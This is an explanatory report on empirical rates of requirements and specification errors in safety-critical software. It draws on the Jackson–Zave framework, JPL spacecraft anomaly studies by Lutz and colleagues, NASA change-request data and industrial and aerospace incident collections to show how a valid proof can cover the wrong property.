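# Empirical rates of requirements and specification errors in safety-critical software

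## How a proof can be correct and still cover the wrong property

Safety-critical software can injure people or wreck equipment if it misbehaves. Examples include flight controls, reactor shutdown systems and infusion pumps. Engineers test nearly all of it, and they also formally verify some of it, which means proving mathematically that the program meets a written specification of what it must do, usually with a computer checking every step. The people who write the specification can leave something out, misunderstand what the system is for, or wrongly describe the environment it will run in, and a proof does not correct these mistakes. Measuring how often they happen requires first defining which cases to count.

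A water-supply alarm illustrates the problem. *Control*, a chapter of the accident casebook *What Went Wrong?*, describes a site that relied on its ordinary water supply for firefighting because the pressure was normally high enough. If the pressure fell, a low-pressure alarm would sound and staff could bring in another supply. Then someone shut off the water by mistake. The water already in the line stayed under pressure, so the alarm stayed silent. The designers had wanted to know whether water was available, but the alarm could detect only low pressure.

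The original story involved no proof, but suppose a small program drives the alarm, and an engineer proves that the program switches it on whenever the gauge reads below some threshold, say 5 bar. The proof is valid and covers every possible sequence of readings. Now someone closes the valve. The gauge still reads 7 bar, where the theorem doesn't require the alarm to be on, and the alarm stays off.

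### Requirements, specifications, faults and failures

In the 1990s, Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave developed much of the vocabulary for analyzing how a correct proof can cover the wrong property. Zave recalls that they felt unable to write meaningful specifications until they better understood some basic issues, including what it means to refine a requirement.

A requirement is what the system must bring about or prevent in the world, such as "if the water supply is off, the alarm sounds." A specification states what the software must do, in a form that someone can check the software against, such as "if the gauge reads below 5 bar, switch the alarm on." *Deriving Specifications from Requirements* (Jackson and Zave, 1995) explains that a specification may mention only events that the machine shares with its surroundings, may constrain only events that the machine controls, and may not depend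 on the future. Its example is a coin-operated turnstile at a zoo. The customer wants nobody to enter without paying, but the controlling computer cannot observe visitors entering. It receives a signal when someone inserts a coin or pushes the barrier, and it can lock or unlock the barrier. The developer therefore has to replace "entries never exceed payments" with a rule about coins, pushes and locks. The replacement is safe only because of certain facts about turnstiles, such as that nobody gets in without pushing first. Similarly, the alarm program has no access to the valve and receives only a number from a gauge.

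Mistakes can occur on either side of that translation. A requirements error is a missing, wrong or misunderstood requirement. A specification error is a specification that permits harmful behaviour, forbids needed behaviour or contradicts itself, whatever the code does. A wrong-property proof is a valid proof of a property that does not guarantee what people required of the system.

A fault is a defect in the software or its specification, while a failure is an occasion on which the system misbehaves. John Rushby points out in *Logic and Epistemology in Safety Cases* (2013) that a fault is not itself random, because it produces a failure every time the same circumstances recur. Failures involve chance because the circumstances vary. The alarm had its fault from the day it was installed, but could have gone years without a failure until somebody closed a valve with the line under pressure.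 A clean operating record is therefore weak evidence that the specification was right, unless the record includes unusual circumstances like that one.

Rushby describes the traditional goal of formal verification as rather narrow: to show that one description of a system satisfies another. This goal does not include checking whether the specification is relevant and complete, or whether the assumptions fit the environment. The proof also does not establish that the compiler, operating system and hardware behave as the formal model of the code assumes. A compiler bug can cause the running system to violate a proven property, but the property may still be the right one. A proof covers the wrong property only when the error is in the choice of what to prove or in what the property assumes about the environment.

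### Where the argument can break

Jackson and Zave's scheme puts the whole matter in one line:

D, S ⊢ R

Here R is the requirement, S is the specification and D is the domain knowledge, which is what the developers know or assume about the world. The symbol ⊢ means that what is on its right follows logically from what is on its left. The University of Waterloo's *Terminology* page, which takes its definitions from the pair's 1997 paper "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering", distinguishes R, S and D by grammatical mood. Statements in D are indicative, describing the environment as it is without the machine or in spite of it. Statements in R and S are optative, which means they express wishes. Verifying the program establishes a separate link, from the code to S. People get what they required only if both links hold and D is true.

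For the alarm, the three parts are short:

- R: if the supply is off, the alarm sounds.
- D: if the supply is off, the gauge reads below 5 bar.
- S: if the gauge reads below 5 bar, the alarm sounds.

R follows from D and S in a single step. Unfortunately D is false.

A level crossing example in *A reference model for requirements engineering*, course slides by Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023), shows how many places there are to go wrong. The requirement is that the gate is down whenever a train is in the crossing. Under the specification, the controller lowers the gate when an approaching train is 200 metres away. The developers assume that the gate takes 10 seconds to come down and that trains travel at less than 20 metres per second. Under these assumptions, a train takes more than 10 seconds to arrive, so the gate is down in time.

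**The specification does not imply the requirement.** If the trigger distance were 150 metres, a train running just under 20 metres per second would arrive in about 7.5 seconds, while the gate was still moving. Both assumptions would be true and the program could meet its specification, but the requirement would not follow from them. Anyone who did the arithmetic would find the error without observing any trains.

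**An assumption about the world is false.** If the trigger is back at 200 metres and the railway introduces trains that run at 30 metres per second, they arrive in under 7 seconds. The reasoning is still valid, but the gate closes too late. Godfrey and colleagues describe a similar failure in an aircraft whose electronics permitted reverse thrust only when sensors detected that the wheels were turning. The design assumed that an aircraft moves along a runway if and only if its wheels turn. On a wet runway, the wheels skimmed over the water without turning, so the pilot could not engage reverse thrust and the aircraft overran. Van Lamsweerde's *From Worlds to Machines* cites the same assumption as a possible cause of an Airbus A320 accident during a landing in the rain at Warsaw.

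**The stated requirement is not what people need.** Even if every assumption is true and the gate is down on time for every train, a car can be stuck between the gate and the rails. Godfrey and colleagues raise this problem with their own example, asking whether drivers and pedestrians have time to clear the tracks and whether the descending gate will get in their way. Van Lamsweerde describes an automatic handbrake that releases when the engine speeds up, since a driver who wants to set off presses the accelerator. Starting the air conditioning also speeds up the engine, so the handbrake can meet its stated requirement and still release when the driver doesn't intend to move.

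These kinds of error are less distinct than the headings suggest. If the engineer behind the alarm wrote D down, the error is a false assumption. If nobody wrote it down, S alone does not imply R, and the error looks like a gap in the derivation. Godfrey and colleagues diagnose the runway accident both ways, as a wrong assumption about the wheels and as an error in deriving the specification from the requirement. The handbrake has the same ambiguity, because van Lamsweerde chains such arguments together, using a requirement at one level to establish a broader one above it. "Release the brake when the engine speeds up" is a mistaken requirement at the lower level, while at the higher level the mistake is an assumption about what a faster engine reveals of the driver's wishes. Two careful people could classify the same accident differently, and this ambiguity affects any count of accidents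 by cause.

If engineers write D, S and R in logic, a computer can check that R follows from D and S. That check would catch the 150-metre trigger, but not the faster train or the trapped car. *SWE-Proof* (2026), a paper on language models that repair software and prove their repairs correct, explains that whether a specification is about the right thing is hard to check mechanically because it depends on how a formal object relates to an informal one. Godfrey and colleagues make the same point about D. Engineers can prove things about a model with mathematics, but they need evidence from the world to show that the model is correct.

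### Four ways for a specification to be defective

Specification errors also differ in form, and the form affects whether anyone can finish the proof. The alarm again supplies the examples.

| Kind of error | Example | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Too weak | "If the gauge reads below 5 bar, the alarm sounds eventually." | A program that waits a week complies. |
| Too strong | "The alarm never sounds while the gauge reads 5 bar or more." | The rule forbids the very warning that staff need when a closed valve traps pressure. |
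| Contradictory | "The alarm sounds whenever the gauge reads below 5 bar, and stays silent during pump tests." | No program can comply if a pump test brings the reading below 5 bar. |
| Trivially true | "The alarm sounds whenever the gauge reads both below 5 bar and above 6 bar." | Every program complies, including one that does nothing. |

*DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) gives exact definitions of four kinds of specification for single procedures. It uses Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. A specification there consists of a precondition, which fixes the admissible inputs, and a postcondition, which fixes the acceptable outputs. Let A(x) be the set of outputs that the postcondition accepts for an admissible input x. The specification is strong if there is at least one admissible input and A(x) has exactly one member for every such input. It is weak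 if A(x) has more than one member for some x, infeasible if A(x) is empty for some x, and vacuous if no input is admissible.

One of Silva and colleagues' examples is a procedure that calculates how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step exceeds a given distance. Its postcondition requires only that the answer not be negative. For a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the right answer is 462. Their tool replaced the body of the procedure with an instruction to return 0, and Dafny verified that version too.

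These definitions are useful because a computer can check them, but they do not establish whether a specification is right. ("Strong" is praise here and is unrelated to "too strong" in the table.) A weak specification may be exactly what people want, as when a route planner may return any of several equally short routes. A strong specification allows only one output for each input, but that output can be wrong. For example, "The alarm is on if and only if the gauge reads below 5 bar" determines the alarm's state for every gauge reading but does not account for the closed valve.

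A contradiction in a specification has opposite effects depending on whether it is in the required output or in the assumptions. If the demands on the output conflict, no program can meet them, so the proof fails and someone may notice. In *Vero*, Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) apply this to a set of test problems for AI systems that write verified programs. They accept a formal proof that no program could satisfy a given specification, or that several specifications can each be satisfied but not all together, as evidence that the test problem is defective. They also acknowledge that a satisfiable specification can still be wrong in meaning. If the assumptions conflict, anything follows from them, so the proof succeeds whatever the program does. Silva and colleagues guard against this by running the checker on a plain falsehood with the same assumptions, and they reject the result if the falsehood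 can be proved.

*Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) catalogues errors in specifications written in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, and many kinds are simple writing mistakes rather than deep misunderstandings. One is writing "the input is valid and the output is correct" instead of "if the input is valid, the output is correct". No program can satisfy the first version when the input is invalid. Another is omitting a pair of parentheses, so that a condition on every element of a list no longer constrains anything. A third is requiring a list of length n for every integer n, including negative ones.

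### The probability in question

Let W be the event that the property was wrong, in the sense that it does not secure what people required of the system. Let V be the event that someone completed the proof. The quantity of interest is

P(W | V),

the probability that the property was wrong, given that the proof was completed.

The chance that a specification is wrong given a completed proof, P(W | V), is easily confused with two other quantities. Suppose, with invented numbers, that engineers write 100 specifications, of which 10 are wrong, and that 4 of the wrong ones contain contradictory demands and so can't be proved. The engineers complete the other 96 proofs. Then P(W), the chance that a specification was wrong before anyone attempted a proof, is 10 percent. P(V | W), the chance of completing a proof when the property is wrong, is 60 percent. P(W | V) is 6 out of 96, or a little over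 6 percent. Only this last figure is relevant to someone who has a finished proof and is deciding whether to trust the system. It is also different from the chance that the system fails on a given day, because an alarm with the wrong property still sounds whenever the pressure actually drops.

Estimating P(W | V) from experience requires a base rate, which is the frequency of an error in a defined population of systems or specifications. The population must include those without the error, so a share of recorded failures is not a base rate. This population is the reference class, and the new case has to belong to it. Rushby suggests picturing the class as all the software that comparable engineering processes might have produced for the same design problem, with the same degree of assurance. Actual records don't supply such a class. The alarm program belongs to several classes, including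 all verified programs, alarm controllers, and the projects of one particular team. The broad class has more cases, but most are unlike the alarm program, while the narrow one may contain only a handful.

An estimate of P(W | V) is useful because safety targets are numerical. Rushby cites targets of a flight-control failure probability below 10⁻⁹ per hour and, for a reactor's protection system, a probability of failure on demand below 10⁻⁶, or fewer than one failure per million times the system is needed. Realistic random testing can demonstrate about 10⁻³ per demand and not much lower, and demonstrating 10⁻⁹ per hour would take some 114,000 years of testing. Assessors therefore rely on other evidence, including proof. If the proof tools are sound, a proof can remove what Rushby calls logic doubt, which is doubt about whether the conclusion follows. It leaves epistemic doubt, which concerns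 what people know about the world and which he summarizes as "Did I prove the right theorems?" Without an estimate of P(W | V), an assessor has little basis for deciding whether to use the next week for checking the proof again or for closing the valve and watching the gauge.

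## Requirements errors in spacecraft software, from system test to flight

The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) builds and operates robotic spacecraft for NASA, and its engineers file a report when a spacecraft behaves unexpectedly. Robyn Lutz, a computer scientist at JPL and Iowa State University, has spent much of her career studying the causes of the problems in these reports. The software had been tested rather than proved correct, so we cannot estimate P(W | V) directly from the reports. They do show what careful engineers left out or misunderstood, and when somebody noticed.

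### Voyager and Galileo in system testing

Lutz (1993), in *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems*, examined 387 software errors that engineers found during integration and system testing of two uncrewed spacecraft, Voyager and Galileo. She counted an error as safety-related if its effects could have been significant or catastrophic. In this field, "safety" mostly means the survival of the mission. Lutz classified 87 Voyager errors and 122 Galileo errors as safety-related, together 54 percent of the total.

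Lutz traced each error back in three steps. She first identified the program fault, the defect in the software itself. She then looked for the human error behind the fault, such as misreading an interface description, and finally for a flaw in the work process that had made the human error likely, such as poor communication between systems engineers and programmers. Suppose the water-supply alarm stayed silent because the program treated a reading in pounds per square inch as a reading in bar. The program fault is a missing conversion, and the human error is a misunderstanding about the gauge. The process flaw might be that nobody gave the programmers the gauge's data sheet.

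The program faults were of four types. The alarm examples here are invented.

| Program fault | Meaning | How it might look in the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | The function is there but does the wrong thing. | The alarm sounds for one second and stops. |
| Operating | A necessary operation is absent, often a check that incoming data are reasonable. | The program accepts a reading of minus 40 bar from a broken gauge. |
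| Conditional | A condition or limit has the wrong value. | The threshold is 0.5 bar instead of 5. |
| Interface | The software interacts wrongly with another component. | The program takes pounds per square inch for bar. |

Behavioural faults accounted for 52 percent of the safety-related errors on Voyager and 47 percent on Galileo, together a little over 100 of the 209. These figures describe only the first of the three steps and are not the share of requirements errors. A behavioural fault is a departure from the functional requirements, and a proof is very good at catching such departures if the requirements are written down.

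The main human error behind the behavioural, operating and conditional faults was a failure to recognize a requirement, either because people did not know about it or because they misunderstood it. When Lutz traced the causes one step further back, the most common flaw was that nobody had identified the requirement. Among the 209 safety-related errors, missing requirements played a part in nearly half of those that involved a failure to recognize requirements.

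Interface faults, by contrast, came overwhelmingly from poor communication between a development team and other groups, often the systems engineers, and seldom from within a team. Programmers lacked documentation of how the hardware behaved, or nobody had written down the interface specifications or passed them on. In Jackson and Zave's terms, the programmers' domain knowledge D was incomplete or false.

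An attempt to prove that the code met its specification would have exposed a programmer's misreading of a written requirement, but not a requirement that nobody had written down. It would have exposed a misunderstanding about hardware only if whoever wrote the formal specification did not share it. Lutz's categories do not separate these cases, so her percentages cannot be used to calculate how many errors verification would have missed.

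Lutz found that 73 percent of conditional faults were safety-related, compared with 54 percent of all errors. Imprecise or unsystematic specifications were more than twice as likely to accompany safety-related functional faults as other functional faults. She concluded that safety-related errors tend to start with inadequate requirements, while other errors more often start in the design phase. If that holds generally, a count that pools all errors will understate the role of requirements in the safety-related ones.

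She recommended, among other things, writing formal specifications in addition to the ones in ordinary language, and requiring "defensive design", which includes checking that inputs are valid and deciding in advance what the software should do under unexpected conditions. Formal notation can expose vagueness in the requirements people have thought of, and defensive design gives the software some protection when something happens that they didn't predict.

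NASA engineers later held a kaizen, a structured workshop for improving how an organization works, and identified 130 root causes. Most stemmed from inadequate understanding of the requirements and design of a function or interface, not from coding errors (NASA, 2013). This supports Lutz's general finding, but it doesn't provide a figure for requirements alone because it combines them with design.

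### The Mars rovers in testing

Lutz and Mikulski (2004) revisited the question with newer spacecraft in *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems*. Their testing data were 463 anomaly reports from integration and system testing of the Mars Exploration Rovers. Testers file an anomaly report whenever behaviour surprises them, even if the software turns out to be right, so the reports include misunderstandings that a list of bugs would leave out.

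Lutz and Mikulski adapted an IBM scheme called Orthogonal Defect Classification, which records when an anomaly occurred, what triggered it, what the engineers changed in response, and the type of change. They each classified every report independently and settled disagreements by discussion, according to *Resolving Requirements Discovery in Testing and Operations* (2003), which also applies the scheme to 189 critical reports from spacecraft already in flight. In both sets, they looked for reports that had taught the engineers something new about the requirements.

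| What the report revealed | How the project responded | Rover testing (463 reports) | Flight (189 critical reports) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing or incomplete requirement | Changed the flight software | 46 | 11 |
| Missing requirement or unforeseen interaction | Changed the operating procedures | 3 | 7 |
| Confusion about a correct requirement | Improved the documentation | 5 | 3 |
| Confusion about a correct requirement | Changed nothing | 26 | 4 |
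| Total | | 80 | 25 |

The 46 missing or incomplete requirements in the top row often involved timing or start-up. In one case, the requirements omitted the need for a component to wait until a motor had finished its first movement. In another, the software had to re-enable a reset driver during a reboot. In a third, testing revealed an abnormal situation in which certain interfaces had to be temporarily disabled. All three depend on how one part of the spacecraft affects another, and a person specifying a single component could easily overlook them.

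The 46 reports are 21 percent of the 218 rover reports that led engineers to change the flight software, and 10 percent of all 463 reports. The first percentage is the share of those changes made because a requirement was missing. The second is the share of surprises in testing caused by a missing requirement that engineers later added to the software. A reader who sees "21 percent" without the denominator could take it for either share, or for a claim that a fifth of requirements were missing, which neither calculation supports.

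The share was about the same in an earlier analysis of the first 326 rover reports, where 35 of the 160 reports that led to flight-software changes, or 22 percent, involved missing or incomplete requirements. The number of reports that ended with nothing fixed fell from 67 to 64 between the two papers, even though the later set had 137 more reports. Either some reports moved to another category or one of the counts is slightly off. This makes little difference to the count of 46, but the categories are judgements about written reports, and people can revise them.

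### Seven spacecraft in flight

The 189 in-flight reports come from Galileo, Mars Global Surveyor, Cassini/Huygens, Deep Space 1, Mars Climate Orbiter, Mars Polar Lander and Stardust. All were in the highest criticality category, meaning, for example, that the projects judged a recurrence to carry unacceptable or catastrophic risk. Engineers changed the flight software in 44 cases. *Operational Anomalies as a Cause of Safety-Critical Requirements Evolution* (Lutz and Mikulski, 2003) breaks those cases down by what the engineers did.

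| Response to the anomaly | Reports |
|---|---|
| Changed the code only | 15 |
| Added a new requirement | 11 |
| Changed the design logic | 9 |
| Corrected an earlier software patch | 2 |
| Sent an existing contingency command | 1 |
| Decided against making the fix | 1 |
| Unclassified, for lack of information | 5 |
| Total | 44 |

New requirements account for 11 of the 44 reports, or 25 percent. If all five unclassified reports also needed new requirements, the share would be 36 percent. The 11 are 6 percent of all 189 critical reports.

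Lutz and Mikulski were surprised to find that these changes were rarely due to incorrect earlier requirements. In all 11 cases, the engineers added a requirement instead of correcting an old one. All 11 may still count as requirements errors, but the existing requirements were mostly correct and did not cover the situations where the problems arose.

Seven of the 11 involved rare events. In three of these, an unlikely sequence of events caused an overflow. In one, both units of a redundant pair failed, the message queue overflowed, and the computer restarted. In a fourth case, software requested data just as the data became unavailable, and several components lost synchronization. In a fifth, debris drifted into view and interfered with the spacecraft's ability to determine its position. The remaining two involved an unusual path through the code and the use of obsolete data. With better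 foresight, engineers could in principle have written a requirement for each of these cases before launch.

The other four are harder to classify because the new requirement compensated for a hardware failure or limitation. In one case, a damaged solar panel could not deploy as planned, so engineers gave the software a new capability. In another, noise from a nearby antenna corrupted some transducer readings and caused needless resets, so engineers had the software compensate for the noise. A third requirement dealt with a spacecraft that rotated unexpectedly whenever a thruster fired. In the fourth case, the software had correctly switched off a failed component, but engineers then realized that its two backups might fail in a worse way, so they added a requirement to let the software switch back to whichever component had failed least.

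A requirement added because a solar panel broke was not necessarily missing at launch. Engineers cannot repair a panel on the way to Mars, but they can transmit new software, so they use software to compensate for problems it did not cause. The antenna noise is less clear-cut, since the antenna and the transducers were presumably in the same places before launch, and the specification may have rested on a false assumption about their readings. If none of the four counts as an original requirements error, the number falls from 11 to 7.

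The 11 include only requirements that ended up in the flight software. Engineers handled another seven critical anomalies with new operating procedures, and counting these would raise the total to 18 of the 189. In one of the seven, the spacecraft performed an aerobraking manoeuvre twice because someone had loaded software into an area of memory that was in use, and engineers added a procedure to prevent this from happening again.

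Lutz and Mikulski considered whether changes on the ground were hiding defects in the flight-software requirements and concluded that they were not. They found six flight-software problems that engineers had handled without changing the flight software, and judged that none would have changed its requirements even if someone had foreseen it. One of the six led to a procedure for recovering commands lost in a software crash. The companion paper on testing and operations describes what appears to be the same incident but classifies it as a newly discovered requirement. Both classifications make sense, because the spacecraft and its operators together had to be able to recover the commands, but the software alone did not.

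The same 189 reports therefore yield quite different percentages:

| What counts | Out of the 44 flight-software changes | Out of all 189 critical reports |
|---|---|---|
| New software requirements for rare events only | 7 (16%) | 7 (4%) |
| All new software requirements | 11 (25%) | 11 (6%) |
| New requirements for software or procedures | does not apply | 18 (10%) |
| New requirements and confusion about existing ones | does not apply | 25 (13%) |

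The top row is probably the closest match for a question about proofs of the wrong property, since it excludes hardware failures and the work of human operators. It is imperfect because some of the problems behind the 15 code-only changes might have remained after a proof, although Lutz and Mikulski reasonably classified the changes as code. They included adjustments to a timeout and updates to filters, and the right value for a timeout depends on how the spacecraft and its surroundings behave. If a formal specification had contained the original value, the program could have satisfied it.

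### When the software is right and people are surprised

In 31 of the rover reports and seven of the critical in-flight reports, the software met its requirements, but the people testing or operating it had expected something else. Lutz and Mikulski call this requirements confusion.

One tester thought that a telemetry channel gave the current value of a counter. It gave the highest value the counter had reached, which a reset did not change, because the fault-protection software needed the worst case over a period of time. Another tester sent commands to a unit that was switched off and assumed that the unit would reject them. The commands ran when the unit restarted, as specified. In flight, the words "deploy" and "stow" caused confusion because, for one instrument cover, "deploy" meant close and "stow" meant open.

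These cases are not specification errors, so a proof of the relevant property would have proved the right thing. Some of them were still dangerous. On one spacecraft, battery power dropped because operators had misunderstood what a command would do. Lutz and Mikulski recommend taking such reports seriously even when the software needs no repair, because behaviour that confuses testers may later confuse operators. Whether it does is an open question, and they note that no project has volunteered to test it by leaving the confusions uncorrected.

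Confusion has another implication for formal verification, which the JPL papers do not discuss. Some testers misunderstood how a counter or a command worked, even though they were trained and had access to the documentation. A verification engineer relies on the same kind of documentation to write a formal specification. If that engineer had formalized the tester's understanding of the counter, verification of the correct software would have failed and exposed the disagreement. If the programmer had shared the misunderstanding, the proof would have succeeded on incorrect software. Individual misunderstandings appeared in about 7 percent of the rover reports, but the 31 reports can't show how often two people would make the same mistake.

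### A NASA mission where coding faults dominated

In the largest of the NASA datasets, by contrast, coding, interface and integration faults combined nearly equaled or exceeded requirements and design faults combined. Goseva-Popstojanova and Hamill, in *Software Faults, Failures, and Fixes*, analyzed about 2,500 change requests that engineers had filed over ten years on a safety-critical NASA mission whose software had 21 major components and millions of lines of code. Coding faults, requirements faults and data problems were the most common types, and together they accounted for 82 to 86 percent of the requests in each release.

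Coding faults were even more common among on-orbit and safety-critical failures. Only 3 percent of the requests, or about 75, came from problems on orbit, and coding faults caused 53 percent of those. They also caused almost half of the safety-critical failures, which made up less than 9 percent of the total. This seems to conflict with Lutz's finding that safety-related errors on Voyager and Galileo tended to come from inadequate requirements.

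Part of the explanation is probably how far back each team looked for a cause. *Exploring the missing link* (Hamill and Goseva-Popstojanova, 2012) reports that project analysts on the larger mission chose one fault type for each request from a fixed list. Lutz began with the program fault and then asked what misunderstanding had produced it. If a programmer wrote the wrong limit because no one had explained the hardware, an analyst could reasonably record a coding fault, while Lutz would have traced the fault to the missing explanation. Similarly, Goseva-Popstojanova and Hamill group interface faults with coding faults in their comparison, whereas Lutz attributes most of them to people who did not understand how the parts fitted together.

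The two datasets also had different criteria for what to report. The change requests covered software that failed to conform to a requirement, while a JPL anomaly report could cover anything unexpected. Software that met every written requirement but still did something harmful would fit naturally in an anomaly report. It would fit poorly in a change request unless someone could point to a broader requirement that it violated. The change requests do include many requirements faults, but they may omit some of the cases most relevant to a wrong-property proof.

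Requirements changes were more common among the repairs than requirements faults were among the fault types. Goseva-Popstojanova and Hamill found that 33 percent of the requests led to changes in the code alone, 39 percent to changes in the requirements alone, and 14 percent to changes in both. Requirements documents changed in 53 percent of cases. Where engineers changed only the requirements, the code may have been right and the document wrong, or the engineers may have found the error before there was any code to change. Hamill and Goseva-Popstojanova give the example of a missing requirement, which reviewers can fix by adding the requirement if they find the error early, but which also needs new code if it is found after release.

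Analysis uncovered almost half of the problems on this mission, and testing uncovered 38 percent. Testing did better only for coding faults, of which it found 50 percent against 39 percent for analysis. Analysis therefore found more of the requirements faults, which makes sense if a test takes its expected result from the same requirement that is wrong.

### From the errors found to the errors that remain

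Nearly all of the errors in these studies were ones that engineers caught before launch. A large number of them could mean that the requirements were poor and that many errors remain, or that the testing was thorough and few do. Suppose that testing finds a fraction d of all the missing requirements in a system, and that it found F of them. The number left over is

F × (1 − d) / d.

For the rovers, F is 46. If testing found 90 percent of the missing requirements, about five remained at launch, and if it found half, 46 remained. The anomaly reports give F but not d, and estimating d would require knowing how many missing requirements went unnoticed.

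Lutz and Mikulski suggest that testing was doing a good job of removing requirements defects. Most critical anomalies in the earlier testing of Voyager and Galileo had involved requirements or interfaces, but relatively few critical anomalies in flight did, and those few called for new requirements rather than corrections. They may well be right, but the comparison is mostly between different spacecraft. Only Galileo is in both sets, and the in-flight counts combine it with six others. Some missing requirements may also have gone unnoticed for a whole mission, just as the fault in the water-supply alarm went unnoticed until somebody closed the valve.

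The larger NASA mission allows a better comparison because the same components appear before and after deployment. Components with more problems during development and testing also tended to have more problems on orbit, so finding many errors in a component was a reason to expect more. Goseva-Popstojanova and Hamill note that other researchers have found the opposite pattern elsewhere, so the relationship may depend on the project. Their result covers faults of every type and does not isolate requirements faults.

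Shares are even less reliable than counts as a guide to what remains, because the share of requirements errors rises whenever engineers remove other errors. If a perfect proof of the code had eliminated the 15 code-only changes and the nine design changes among the 44 in flight, the share of new requirements would have risen from 25 percent (11 of 44) to 55 percent (11 of 20) without any additional requirements errors. The same thing can happen in testing. By the time of system tests, programmers have usually removed many coding mistakes from individual components, so misunderstandings between components make up a larger proportion of what is left. A well-checked system can therefore have a high share of requirements errors but a small number of them.

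The in-flight data allow a rough calculation that is closer to a base rate. Seven spacecraft produced 11 critical anomalies that led to new software requirements, or about 1.6 per spacecraft. Without the four hardware cases, the average is one. Neither average is the probability that a spacecraft had such an error, because several anomalies could have come from the same spacecraft while others had none. The missions also differed greatly in length. Galileo had been in space since 1989, while NASA lost Mars Polar Lander during its landing in 1999, less than a year after launch, and a lost spacecraft generates no more anomaly reports. Accident investigations are a better source on such losses.

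Even a reliable figure of one requirements error per spacecraft would not show how often a proven property is wrong, because flight software has to satisfy many requirements and a proof may cover only a few. If a spacecraft had 1,000 stated requirements and lacked one that it needed, an engineer could prove all 1,000 and still have a defective system, although each proven property might be correct. This would count as one error in 1,000 for someone who wants to trust a single property, but as one defective system out of one for someone who wants to trust the whole spacecraft.

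## Specification faults among 34 industrial and 55 aerospace incidents

Most of the errors that Lutz and her colleagues counted never destroyed anything, because engineers caught them in testing or worked around them in flight. Two other collections, one covering industrial control systems and the other mostly spacecraft and aircraft, start with incidents that killed or injured people, wrecked equipment or came close to doing so. Their percentages measure different things, although both are often cited for the claim that requirements cause about 40 percent of such incidents.

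### Control systems in industry

In 1995 the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, published *Out of Control*, a booklet about control systems. These systems start, stop and regulate a machine or plant. HSE analysed 34 incidents in which a control system had gone wrong. The consequences included fatal crushing, amputations, gas releases, an acid spill and a drilling rig that began to list. The percentages below are from FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* (2004). The counts are the only whole numbers that fit those percentages and add up to 34.

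| Primary cause | Share | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Inadequate specification | 44% | 15 |
| Changes after commissioning (bringing the equipment into service) | 20% | 7 |
| Design and implementation | 15% | 5 |
| Operation and maintenance | 15% | 5 |
| Installation and commissioning | 6% | 2 |

HSE (2003) reissued the booklet with the 1995 analysis unchanged and maintained that the findings were still valid despite substantial advances in control technology. They may still be, but the incidents date from a time when relays and simple interlocks performed many of the functions that software performs now. The collection was not limited to software, and some of the 15 specification incidents may have involved none.

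Control engineers also use "specification" more broadly than Jackson and Zave do, to include how reliable a safety function must be and what backup it needs. If the designers of the water-supply alarm had decided that one gauge was enough and it broke, an investigator could reasonably blame the specification for not requiring a second. A proof about the alarm program might still have covered the right property, because the program's intended behaviour was not the problem.

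The incidents were not a random sample. HSE describes the booklet's main purpose as raising awareness, through case studies in which obvious defects could have been prevented. A case suits that purpose if somebody investigated it thoroughly and the lesson is clear, and few incidents get that much attention. Johnson and Bowell's *Using Software Development Standards to Analyse Accidents* reports on visits to ten organisations that supplied or used control systems. One company had 750 incidents a year and investigated six in detail, only one of which involved a special investigation of the control system. Users often found it hard to tell whether the control system had played any part.

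This filtering could have raised or lowered the 44 percent figure. Equipment that meets a bad specification shows no damage afterwards, so a superficial investigation could easily miss the error. Thorough investigators tend to trace causes back to early decisions, so they are more likely to blame the specification.

HSE also had to choose one primary cause for each incident, classified by the stage in the system's life at which the cause arose. In *Learning from incidents involving electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, Bowell, Cleland and Emmet (2002) set out plans for a successor study with more incidents. They warned that an engineer and a usability expert might assess the causes of the same incident differently, and that both views might be equally valid.

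Johnson and Bowell's worked example, a death at an American gravel-washing plant, shows how difficult the choice can be. A mechanic was clearing frozen material from a mill that had two motor-driven screws. He had started the motors to shift the last of it when a circuit breaker tripped and the blades stopped. He went back into the mill without switching anything off. An electrician and the foreman, who were investigating the breaker, reset it. About three months earlier, someone had modified the mill's programmable controller so that, unintentionally, it restored power after a power failure to any component whose switch was still on. The blades therefore started turning with the mechanic inside.

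Johnson and Bowell suggest that an initial analysis might call this a modification failure, because checks after the reprogramming did not reveal the automatic restart. In HSE's scheme, it would then count as a change after commissioning. Someone who thought the main failure was that nobody had locked out the power during repairs could classify it under operation and maintenance.

It could also be a specification error. Suppose the engineer who modified the controller had proved that the motors run only while their buttons are in the "run" position. The buttons were in that position when the mechanic died, so the proof could have been valid. The plant needed a different property, that after a power failure the motors stay off until somebody deliberately restarts them.

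Thirty-four incidents is a small sample. If HSE had drawn them at random from a much larger set of similar incidents, 15 out of 34 would give a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 29 to 61 percent for the share due to specification. (This uses Wilson's formula, which works better for small samples than the usual textbook approximation.) The share also depends on how a few incidents are classified. With three fewer attributed to specification, it would be 35 percent. With three more, it would be 53 percent, making specification the majority cause. If all seven changes after commissioning were really errors in specifying the change, as one reading of the mill accident suggests, the share would be 65 percent.

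### Software that behaved unexpectedly in aerospace

Prokop's *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance* analyses a newer and larger collection of 55 software incidents from 1962 to 2023, which two NASA teams gathered over two years. Of these, 49 involved spacecraft, launch vehicles, aircraft or missiles. The other six involved medical devices or commercial systems, and include failures of the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine and a worldwide Facebook outage.

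An incident qualified if software had acted unexpectedly or failed to act, if the result was serious or nearly so, and if, in hindsight, someone could perhaps have written the software differently. The teams included every credibly documented case they could find. This selection probably favours famous failures over obscure ones, and like the HSE collection it leaves out systems that never had an incident, so neither percentage is a base rate.

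Prokop classified each incident by asking a series of questions about it. The counts below come from her table of individual incidents.

| Question | Incidents | Share of 55 |
|---|---|---|
| Could adding code have averted the problem? ("missing code") | 22 | 40% |
| Was the problem reasonably unknowable in advance? ("unknown-unknown") | 9 | 16% |
| Was it a traditional computer science or programming error? | 10 | 18% |
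| Did a compiler, programming language, operating system or development tool cause it? | 0 | 0% |

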